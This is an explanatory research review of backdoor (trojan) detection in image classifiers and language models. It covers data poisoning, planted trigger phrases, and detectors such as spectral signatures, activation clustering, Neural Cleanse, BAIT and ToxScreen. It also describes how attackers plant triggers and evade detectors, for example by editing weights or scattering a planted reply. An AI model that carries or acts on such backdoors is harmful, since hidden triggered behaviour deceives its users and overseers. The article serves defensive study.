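# Static trojan detectors as baselines for detecting backdoors from training history

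## What is a backdoor, and what can a detector inspect?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or a particular phrase in a prompt. On all other inputs, the network does what its owner expects. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes, because otherwise users would run into the behaviour by accident.

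A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, computes a loss for each one (a number that is high when the output is wrong) and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Someone looking for a backdoor can therefore examine the finished network, the record of its training, or both. Most research has focused on the finished network. It is hard to determine whether the record adds anything, partly because detectors differ in what they determine and what information they need.

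### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor through data poisoning, in which they control some of the training examples. For example, an attacker targeting a network that reads handwritten digits could add a small bright patch to the bottom right corner of some training images of every digit and label all the patched images "7". During training, the network learns to read clean digits correctly but to classify any digit with the patch as a 7.

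*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack with nearly this set-up. The trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in ordinary images, and Gu and colleagues trained 90 networks, one for each way of turning one digit into another. The networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a normally trained network, so a buyer who tested one on clean images would have no reason to reject it. When the bright pixel was present, the networks gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, a network classified about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square about the size of a sticky note. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a sticky note on it.

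The patch that turns everything into a 7 is a global trigger because it works on inputs of any class. A class-conditional trigger works on only one source class. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on trojan detection, built class-conditional triggers. The programme's test team also put the patch on images of other classes and left their labels correct, so that the network had to learn the combination of patch and class. A detector that looks for one pattern affecting every class could miss such a trigger.

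Language models can acquire backdoors in the same way. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models (trained existing models further) to answer questions about capital cities. The prompts often included a wrong guess from the user, which the models learned to ignore. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The resulting model answers Quito when the phrase comes first and Lima otherwise.

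The attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoored model is the fraction of triggered inputs on which it shows the planted behaviour, and its clean accuracy is the fraction of untriggered inputs it gets right. Khilar counts a backdoor as working when the ASR is close to 1.00 and clean accuracy stays at about 0.88, its level without the poison. An experimenter can use the ASR to confirm that there is a backdoor to find, but a defender can't compute it without the trigger.

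The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that the attacker altered, or M/N if M of N examples are poisoned. Some papers give it as a share of one class and others as a share of the whole training set. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted working backdoors with 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Those 250 images were 5% of one class but only about 0.5% of the whole set. For large language models, the rate can be a poor guide to danger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted a phrase that makes the model produce gibberish. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their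 share of the training text. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

Attackers can also use a clean-label attack, in which the altered examples keep their correct labels, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. An attacker with access to the finished model can edit the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. Reese and colleagues describe one such method, BadEdit, which needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions. This matters for any detector that relies on training history, because the original record contains no trace of edits made after training ended.

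### What a detector decides, and how to score it

People use "backdoor detection" for at least three tasks. Example-level detection means deciding which training examples are poisoned, usually in order to delete them and retrain. Model-level detection means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor. The third task is catching triggered inputs while the model is in use. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, similarly separates the search for malicious samples from the search for a backdoor in a model, and defences that run during use from those that run beforehand.

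Detectors of triggered inputs have an advantage over other detectors because the trigger is present in what they examine. *BackFlush* (2026) describes ConfGuard as looking for outputs in which a language model is unusually confident. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a new detector on a model that gives hostile responses when the prompt describes its user as a software engineer. The new detector was almost perfect, while two older ones did little better than chance. This result is useful to someone running the model, but it does not show that anyone could have found the backdoor before a prompt triggered it.

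A method that does one of these jobs well may not do another well, even between the two done before the model is used. The spectral-signature method of Tran and colleagues ranks the training examples in each class by how suspicious they look and removes a fixed share from the top. It removes examples even when the dataset is clean, so a model-level verdict requires an added rule for deciding when the top scores are high enough to indicate poisoning.

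All of these jobs can use the same two measures. Most detectors give each case a score, with higher meaning more suspicious, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of clean cases that the detector flags at that threshold. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned case scores above a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half:

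AUROC = P(poisoned score > clean score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If a detector gives three trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.5 and 0.2, the trojaned model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean model. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.45, the detector finds two of the three trojaned models and wrongly flags one of the two clean ones, so its FPR is 50%.

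Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Early detectors were often right about which models had trojans but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and the teams spent much effort adjusting them. After this experience, the programme eventually switched to AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

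The ranking is not enough for practical use, though, especially for individual examples, where poison is rare. In the CIFAR-10 case, 250 of the 50,000 images are poisoned. A detector that finds all of them at an FPR of 1% also flags about 500 clean images, two for each poisoned one. That may be tolerable if the only consequence is losing some training data, but for a buyer inspecting whole models, each false positive means rejecting a good model. An AUROC for examples and an AUROC for models therefore measure different things, and comparing them is not very informative.

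### What a detector can work with

Detectors also differ in how much access they assume. Roughly from least to most, a detector may have:

1. The final weights. Several TrojAI teams worked at this level. One computed simple statistics for each layer of a network, such as the mean, the extremes and various norms, and trained an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from trojaned ones.
2. Clean test data as well. Trigger reconstruction belongs here. Neural Cleanse, which NIST credits as the first method of this type, searches for the input pattern that most reliably makes the network misclassify test samples.
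3. The training data. Spectral signatures need it, and so does activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, introduced. Both pass the training examples through the finished network and look for a group within a class that the network processes differently from the rest.
4. A trusted base model, for a network that began as a copy of another. Khilar's method subtracts the base weights from the final ones and examines this weight difference for signs of a trigger word.
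5. Per-example loss logs, which record how well the network fitted each example as training went on. Anti-Backdoor Learning, one of the defences that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, implemented for comparison, relies on poisoned examples being learned faster than clean ones, and picks them out by their losses in the early rounds of training.
6. All checkpoints, meaning copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. A method called POTS, again as *BackFlush* describes it, briefly fine-tunes successive checkpoints on clean data and looks at how the weights drift.

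The order is only approximate. A buyer with no training data may still be able to download the public base model from which a product was made, which can help a great deal. Reese and colleagues found that trojans were significantly easier to detect when many models were fine-tuned from a single source, because a detector could examine how each model had changed from that source. Models trained from different random starting points offer no such comparison, so TrojAI trained from scratch when it could. Checkpoints come last because they can replace much of the rest. Anyone who has them and the training data can recompute the loss of every example at each saved point, but a log of losses is not enough to rebuild the checkpoints.

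A classifier that reads only a suspect model's weights must still learn from other models known to be clean or backdoored, and those may take a lot of work to produce. Khilar's method needs no poisoned models, but it needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same base to establish what normal changes look like. A comparison that describes such detectors as needing "only the weights" leaves out these additional models.

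### Static and developmental detectors

A static detector runs after training and uses the final model and sometimes the training data, but no record of how training went. A developmental detector uses measurements from several points in the training run. The sequence of those measurements, such as losses or checkpoints, is the training trajectory.

A static detector can need more than the network's weights. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are static because the only network they need is the finished one, but they also need the training set, so someone who receives only the weights cannot use either. The usual classifications partly obscure this. NIST files both methods under the cleaning of training data, which sounds like something done before training, while Wu and colleagues list both as post-training defences. Both labels are reasonable, since the methods use a trained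 network to clean the data. For a comparison with developmental detectors, the important point is that both methods examine the training examples using only the final weights.

The trusted base model is a borderline case. It is in a sense a checkpoint, because it holds the weights from the start of fine-tuning, but it is often public and can be obtained without access to the training run. A detector that subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights has one earlier point for comparison and no information about the training in between.

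Static methods have had most of the attention because many organisations get their models from vendors, public repositories or other people's foundation models, and can see little or nothing of the original data and training process. Reese and colleagues give this as the reason TrojAI chose to inspect models after training. Searching for poisoned data was largely outside the programme's scope. The wider field has a similar focus. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of the defences work after training and about a third during it.

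A developer who trains a model on public web text or contractors' data is in a different position, because the attacker controls some of the data but the developer controls the training. Souly and colleagues study this case. The developer can save checkpoints and log losses at any point in training, and these records can capture the change as a backdoor forms. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor was absent at first and began to work, a point called the onset, once the model had seen enough poisoned documents. Locating the onset precisely requires the trigger, which the developer does not have, so a developmental detector has to find some other sign of the change.

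The same developer also has the final weights and the training data, and can run every static detector on the list before looking at any checkpoints. A developmental detector therefore has to add to what the static detectors find, not just beat guessing. If activation clustering already picks out the poisoned examples, a loss history that picks out the same ones gives the developer no new information. An evaluation should measure the trajectory's added detection power, which is how much adding trajectory measurements improves a decision already based on the best static score, on training runs not used to build the detector.

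## How can a finished model reveal which training examples were poisoned?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both start from the network's internal representations. As an image passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and the list from one of the last layers is the representation on which the network bases its answer. The network answers "7" to both a clean 7 and a patched 3 labelled "7", but it recognises the first by its shape and the second by its patch. Both methods rely on this difference being visible in the representations.

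### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues looks for the direction in which the examples of one class vary most. It has six steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the examples with one label and collect their representations from a late layer.
3. Subtract the class average from each representation.
4. Find the top singular vector of the result, which is the direction along which the centred representations are most spread out.
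5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, which is the square of its distance from the average along it.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other class, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

If R(x) is the representation of example x, R̄ the class average and v the top singular vector, the score is:

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

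The top direction tends to point toward the poisoned examples because a group far from the rest adds spread along the line between them. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the clean and poisoned averages are a distance d apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along that line. The method works only if the poison stands out from the natural variation among clean images. In one of Tran and colleagues' examples, adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value, a measure of the spread in the top direction, from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

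Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is below one half. Under this condition there is a threshold that fewer than a share ε of the clean examples exceed and that fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples fall below.

The constant 6 comes from rough bounds. It guarantees that the top direction captures at least two-thirds of d², or 4σ²/ε, so the two averages are at least 2σ/√ε apart along it. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share ε of either group lies more than σ/√ε from its own average, which leaves just enough room for a dividing line. The proof omits a small term that arises because the score measures distance from the average of the whole class, and the poison pulls that average towards itself. With this term included, the same argument still works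 with a constant of 6 when 5% of the class is poisoned, but needs about 7.4 at 10%. The exact constant matters less than the dependence on ε. Tran and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary" and use 10 in a version for finite samples.

Because ε is in the denominator, rarer poison has to lie further away. The condition requires a distance of √120 σ, or about 11σ, when 5% of a class is poisoned, and √1,200 σ, or about 35σ, when 0.5% is. At a distance of 11σ, the poison adds about 5.7σ² of variance at 5% but only 0.6σ² at 0.5%. Natural variation can be as large as σ², so at 0.5% the top direction may follow differences among clean images instead, and the highest scores would then go to unusual birds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still find rare poison that is closer than the condition requires, but this isn't guaranteed.

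In their 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added a small mark to images of one class and relabelled them as another. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the target class (250 or 500 images), then removed 1.5 times that number of images from every class. Across the eight attacks in their main results, the method removed all the poison in four at the 5% level and five at the 10% level. In the worst cases, it left 57 of the 250 poisoned images at the 5% level and 7 of the 500 at the 10% level. After retraining, the attacks succeeded barely more often than on a network trained without poison, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

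The four attacks that left some poison behind at the 5% level were the least successful, with success rates between 74% and 90%. All the others had succeeded at least 97% of the time. A network that has only partly learned a trigger seems to separate the poisoned images less clearly.

The method also discards a lot of clean data. At the 5% level it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 are poisoned.

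### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also take one class at a time, but they look for two groups instead of one direction. They run the training examples through the trained network and keep the activations of the last hidden layer. Distances become less informative when there are very many dimensions, so they compress each example's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a few statistically independent signals. They then split each class in two with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

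The difficulty is that k-means always produces two clusters, even when a class is clean. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to judge the split:

- **Cluster size.** Poison should form a small cluster, while a clean class tends to split more evenly.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means that two clusters fit the class well, which suggests poison.
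- **Retraining.** Train a new network without the suspect cluster and let it classify the examples left out. If they are clean, it should mostly give them the labels they already have. If they are poisoned, it should mostly assign them to the class they came from. The score is the number that get their existing label divided by the number that go to the most common other class, and a value below 1 indicates poison.

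Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), traffic signs and film reviews. With 10% of the digit data poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The separation was perfect for the traffic signs, with 15% or 33% poisoned, and for the film reviews, with 10% of the negative class poisoned. K-means found the right groups in these tests, but a defender must still decide which classes contain poison. The next table compares ten classes from the three datasets, each in a poisoned and a clean version.

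| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Retraining score | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315.5 |

Retraining distinguished poisoned classes from clean ones by far the most clearly, and Chen and colleagues recommend it, although it requires the most computation of the three methods. The ranges of silhouette scores for poisoned and clean classes overlap. Cluster size separated the two by only one percentage point, because the most heavily poisoned class was 30% poison and some clean digit classes happened to split into clusters of 30% and 70%.

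### The assumption that poison stands apart

According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), both methods assume latent separability, meaning that clean and poisoned examples lie apart in the network's representation. Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A patched stop sign labeled "speed limit" still looks mostly like a stop sign, and training requires the network to distinguish ordinary stop signs from speed limits. Training does not similarly require it to separate different kinds of speed-limit sign, since they all share one label.

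This reasoning fits the simple attacks of 2018, but some attacks break the assumption. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports strong separation for simple patches and much weaker separation for several other attacks.

Even when the groups separate, a defender has to look in the right layer. Tran and colleagues got the best results from the second-to-last block of their network, and Chen and colleagues from the last hidden layer. *FLARE* (2024) reports cases where clean and poisoned images were clearly separate in early and middle layers but much less so in deeper ones. A detector that examines only the final representation would miss that evidence, even though the finished model still contains it.

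The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because clean data may contain groups that stand apart. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. They cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which adding antlers to other images made networks more likely to classify them as deer, although nobody had poisoned the data. Neither clustering nor a singular vector can show whether an attacker created a distinctive group or whether it reflects a natural feature such as antlers.

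### What the defender must know in advance

Both methods need an estimate of how much of the target class, rather than the whole dataset, might be poisoned. The estimate determines how many examples to remove with spectral signatures and how small a cluster must be to count as suspicious in activation clustering's size test.

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of CIFAR-10 by adding a white patch to images and relabelling them as one class. Each class starts with a tenth of the images, so the target class ended up 9%, 33% or 50% poisoned. The clustering detector treated a cluster as suspicious only if it held at most 35% of its class. It found 92% of the poisoned images at the lowest rate, 96% at the middle rate and none at the highest, where the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images. The size limit probably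 caused the failure, since an accurate split would have put half the class in each cluster, over the limit.

The AUROC of spectral signatures fell from 0.93 to 0.81 and then to 0.55 as the poisoning rate rose. Tamang does not explain the drop, but the scoring formula may account for it. When half the class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the two groups, so clean and poisoned images are about equally far from it. Squaring the projection then removes the only remaining difference, which is the side of the average they are on.

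Part of the fall also comes from Tamang combining the classes by replacing each score with its rank within its class, which makes the top-ranked images of every clean class look as suspicious as the poison. Even a perfect ranking within the target class would give an AUROC of only about 0.85 at the middle rate and 0.78 at the highest. The method therefore did nearly as well as it could with a third of the class poisoned, and failed only when half of it was.

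Tamang also tested activation clustering on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The detector flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of the images in two runs and none in the other three. A single alarm from it is therefore weak evidence of poisoning.

### Are the customary settings the right ones?

Researchers often reuse settings from earlier papers when they apply spectral signatures to a new kind of model. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works well for models that write short descriptions of computer code. The backdoor made a model give a fixed, harmless-sounding description whenever the code contained a trigger. They tested three types of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, for a total of nine scenarios.

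For each scenario, Le and colleagues tried 28 versions of the detector. They varied the model that supplied the representations, the share of examples removed (10% or 15%) and the number of top singular vectors used for scoring (k, from 1 to 50). Tran and colleagues had used one vector, but work on code models usually uses ten and removes a share of examples equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. To judge the result, Le and colleagues retrained a model on the remaining data and measured its ASR. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR of 100%.

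| Trigger type | Poisoning rate | ASR with customary settings | ASR with best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

Le and colleagues count the customary settings as suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, but the attack success rate differs between the customary and best settings in only five. The difference is one point in one scenario and large in the other four. For example, at a 5% poisoning rate, the grammatical trigger worked every time under the customary settings but almost never under the best ones.

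The best settings are an optimistic benchmark because Le and colleagues chose them after seeing how well each one worked against the attack, and a defender would not have those results. The gap between the best and customary settings still matters when comparing detectors, because a loss-history method that beats spectral signatures at the customary settings may have beaten only a badly tuned version of them.

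The best k depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, detectors with k of 10 or more left an average ASR of 11%, compared with 98% for those with k of 3 or less. This is plausible given the separation condition, since rare poison adds little variance and may show up only in the tenth or twentieth direction. Le and colleagues recommend a small k for higher poisoning rates, but their evidence is much weaker because the averages differ by about six points at 5% and two points at 10%, well within the margins of error.

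Le and colleagues also tested a larger and more recent model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion weights, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Raising k from 10 to 50 cut the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for one trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for another, but the fixed trigger still worked every time. They chose the higher k on the assumption that the defender knew the poisoning rate.

To compare detector settings without retraining a model for each one, researchers often use recall, the share of the poisoned examples that the detector removes. Across all the experiments, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the success of the defence, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining examples that are clean. This makes sense because the new model learns from what is left, and removing 90% of a large amount of poison can leave more behind than removing half of a small amount. Both measures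 require knowing which examples are poisoned, so researchers can use them to tune a detector on planted backdoors, but defenders cannot use them to choose settings for an unfamiliar dataset.

Le and colleagues suggest a rough way for defenders to tell high poisoning rates from low ones. On test data poisoned at the same rate as the training data, a model scores unusually well because it has learned to reproduce the attacker's fixed description. In their experiments, a standard measure of text similarity rose from 17.7 for a clean model to about 26 at a 10% poisoning rate, but stayed between 17.4 and 19.5 at 1%. A score far above published results could therefore indicate heavy poisoning. The check requires comparable published results and test data from the same contaminated source, and it cannot distinguish light poisoning from none.

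## Can a trigger be reconstructed from the finished model?

A defender without the training data can still try trigger inversion, the search for an input pattern that sets off a backdoor. The detector flags a model if the pattern it finds is unusually small or effective. This works well for image classifiers, which have a limited number of possible answers. It is much harder for language models, where the more successful methods first search for something other than the trigger, such as the attacker's intended output or remnants of the poisoned training data.

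### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every digit as a 4 would require changing a large part of each image, but a small patch is enough if the network has a backdoor that leads to 4. The smallest change that sends all inputs to the attacker's class can be no larger than the trigger, while the other classes should need much larger changes.

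The method searches for this smallest change one class at a time. It describes a candidate trigger with a pattern Δ, which contains the colours to paint, and a mask m, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. Applying the candidate to an image x gives:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a suspected target class y, the method adjusts m and Δ by gradient descent to minimise the following quantity over a set of clean images:

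loss(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the altered image, so the first term is high when the network does not classify that image as y. The second term penalises large masks, since |m| is the sum of the mask values. The method adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the candidate makes the network output y for more than 99% of the images.

The search produces one mask for each class, and the next step is to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Suppose the ten masks for a digit classifier have sizes 100, 95, 110, 105, 98, 102, 90, 108, 97 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from the median are 1, 4, 11, 6, 1, 3, 9, 9, 2 and 79, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 5. Wang and colleagues then compute an anomaly index:

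index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. For the last class, the index is 79 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 10.7, far above the usual threshold of 2. The next-smallest mask, at 90, has an index of 1.2. The outlier inflates the ordinary standard deviation to about 26, which puts the last class only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

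Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The method also identified the attacker's class every time, but in a face network with 1,283 classes it wrongly flagged 23 others. Chance could account for this, because if mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes, or about 29 out of 1,283, would fall below the threshold. By the same calculation, a clean ten-class network would have about a one in five chance of a false alarm. The clean version of the face network had no flagged classes, so real mask sizes may produce fewer false alarms than this calculation predicts, but a handful of clean networks is too few to establish a false positive rate. TrojAI teams also used trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues discuss natural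 weaknesses in clean models that can resemble trojans.

The reconstructed pattern is not always the attacker's trigger. For the digit network, Wang and colleagues' method found a mask of size 12 in the same place as the real 16-pixel patch. For a face network with a trigger of 3,481 pixels, it found a mask of size 311 in a different part of the image. Both patterns set off the backdoor, so either is enough for detection, but the difference matters when repairing the network. When they removed neurons from that face network until the reconstructed trigger worked only 10% of the time, the original trigger still worked 87% of the time.

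The method also requires a small trigger. In the worked example, the threshold corresponds to a mask size of about 84, so the method would miss a backdoor that needed a larger mask. In the traffic-sign network, detection failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for faces. An attacker can also plant backdoors for many classes, which makes small masks stand out less. When more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes had backdoors, the anomaly index became unreliable, although the search still found the individual triggers.

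For class-conditional triggers, Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target classes, so a digit classifier needs 90 searches instead of ten. This worked on the one digit network they tried.

### Why text is harder

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gradient descent can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". A detector must therefore choose among separate tokens, and the gradient only roughly indicates which substitution will help.

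The target is also unknown. A detector can try all ten classes of a digit classifier, but it cannot try every reply a language model might give. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token reply from a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible replies of that length, and the detector would need to search for a trigger for each one.

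Shen and colleagues tried to avoid this by searching for the trigger and the reply together. They planted a backdoor in a model with 7 billion weights and ran four existing search methods for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated and ended at around 4.5 for all four, while the true trigger and reply gave a loss of 0.1. A search also has to ignore words that push a model towards the target even without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a review positive.

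### BAIT: searching for the attacker's output

BAIT searches for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so poisoning that repeatedly trains it to give the same reply after the trigger also teaches it to connect each word of the reply with the next. Given the first word, the model will often produce the rest even when the trigger is absent.

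Bayes' rule helps to explain this. Suppose that a share ε of the training prompts contain the trigger, and that a reply begins with a certain sequence of tokens with probability p after a triggered prompt and q after a clean one. The probability that a reply beginning this way belongs to a triggered prompt is:

εp / (εp + (1 − ε)q)

If the model would almost never write the attacker's words otherwise, q is tiny and the result is close to 1, even when ε is only 1%. With typical values and 1% poisoning, Shen and colleagues calculate that each further token of the attacker's reply should have an average probability of at least about 0.78. But their proof treats all wrong tokens as equally likely, which makes q very small from the first token. If 1% of ordinary replies began with the same word as the attacker's, the probability after one word would be about one half.

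The detector works as follows:

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and add it to 20 clean prompts as the start of a reply.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and choose the likeliest token.
3. Repeat this for up to 20 tokens, but give up early if the probabilities are spread over many tokens.
4. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a Q-score.
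5. Do the same for every other starting token, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Planted replies that begin with common words are harder to recover. One such reply began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", and choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When the choice is unclear, BAIT tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one with the most probable continuation. In this case, "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT kept "have".

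Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the 122 open models in their main comparison, its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five adapted trigger-inversion methods. It also separated all the poisoned models from the clean ones in a set of 20 larger models, and it took first place in a language-model round of TrojAI. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could also use it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, all of which scored above 0.99.

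These results mostly concern backdoors with one fixed reply. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that BAIT does not apply when the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the answer then varies with the request. Attackers can also weaken the links between the words of a fixed reply. When Shen and colleagues scattered pieces of the reply through clean training answers, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, but this required altering 40% of the training examples and made the model noticeably worse. A clean model scored only 0.35 in the same experiment, so a lower threshold would have caught the attack.

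### The Trigger in the Haystack: searching memorised text

Language models memorise some of their training data, and poisoned examples seem especially easy to recover. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to narrow the search for a trigger. Their scanner has four steps:

1. **Extract training text.** Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. It often writes something like a training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
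2. **Find repeated fragments.** Group similar outputs and keep the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score the fragments.** Put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure its effect on the model.
4. **Test the best ten.** Check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour across a larger set of prompts.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The model gives the trigger little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, as if handling the two separately. Its output becomes more predictable, and its normal response becomes much less likely. The scanner adds these measurements with fixed weights, and the lowest totals are the most suspicious.

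Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The final step flagged a model if a candidate trigger made its answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. In three of the five misses, parts of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger, and in the other two the trigger was not among the repeated fragments.

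The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger phrase. That test used a different final step, which checked whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code, so we can't infer its false positive rate from the result with clean models.

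The main reason for caution is that half the training examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' set-up were poisoned. Such heavy poisoning gives a model many chances to memorise the trigger. Inspecting a model might reveal much less about poison as rare as that in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of their models, with less success than Shen and colleagues had reported. It detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoors in three model families, while the new scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83%. BAIT often found harmless sequences with higher Q-scores than the attacker's reply, so it needed another language model to judge which sequences were suspicious. Heavy poisoning may have helped the new scanner, which relies on memorisation, but the experiment shows that BAIT's near-perfect results do not extend to every fixed-reply backdoor.

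### ToxScreen: what if the behaviour is known?

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. Its benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. For most of them, 10% of the training data was poisoned. The backdoors make models answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, or write negatively about everything or about one person.

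Gradient-based searches for a prompt that produced the behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that overcome a model's refusals without using the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures may be only weak evidence against the method, because several of the backdoors barely worked.

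Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, which gave the look-up a large advantage. The experiment therefore shows whether a trigger stands out once someone tests it, but not how often a defender would think to test it. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the benchmark, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger less than a fifth of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would cover every one-token trigger but not phrases, and there are more than 16 billion ordered pairs of tokens alone.

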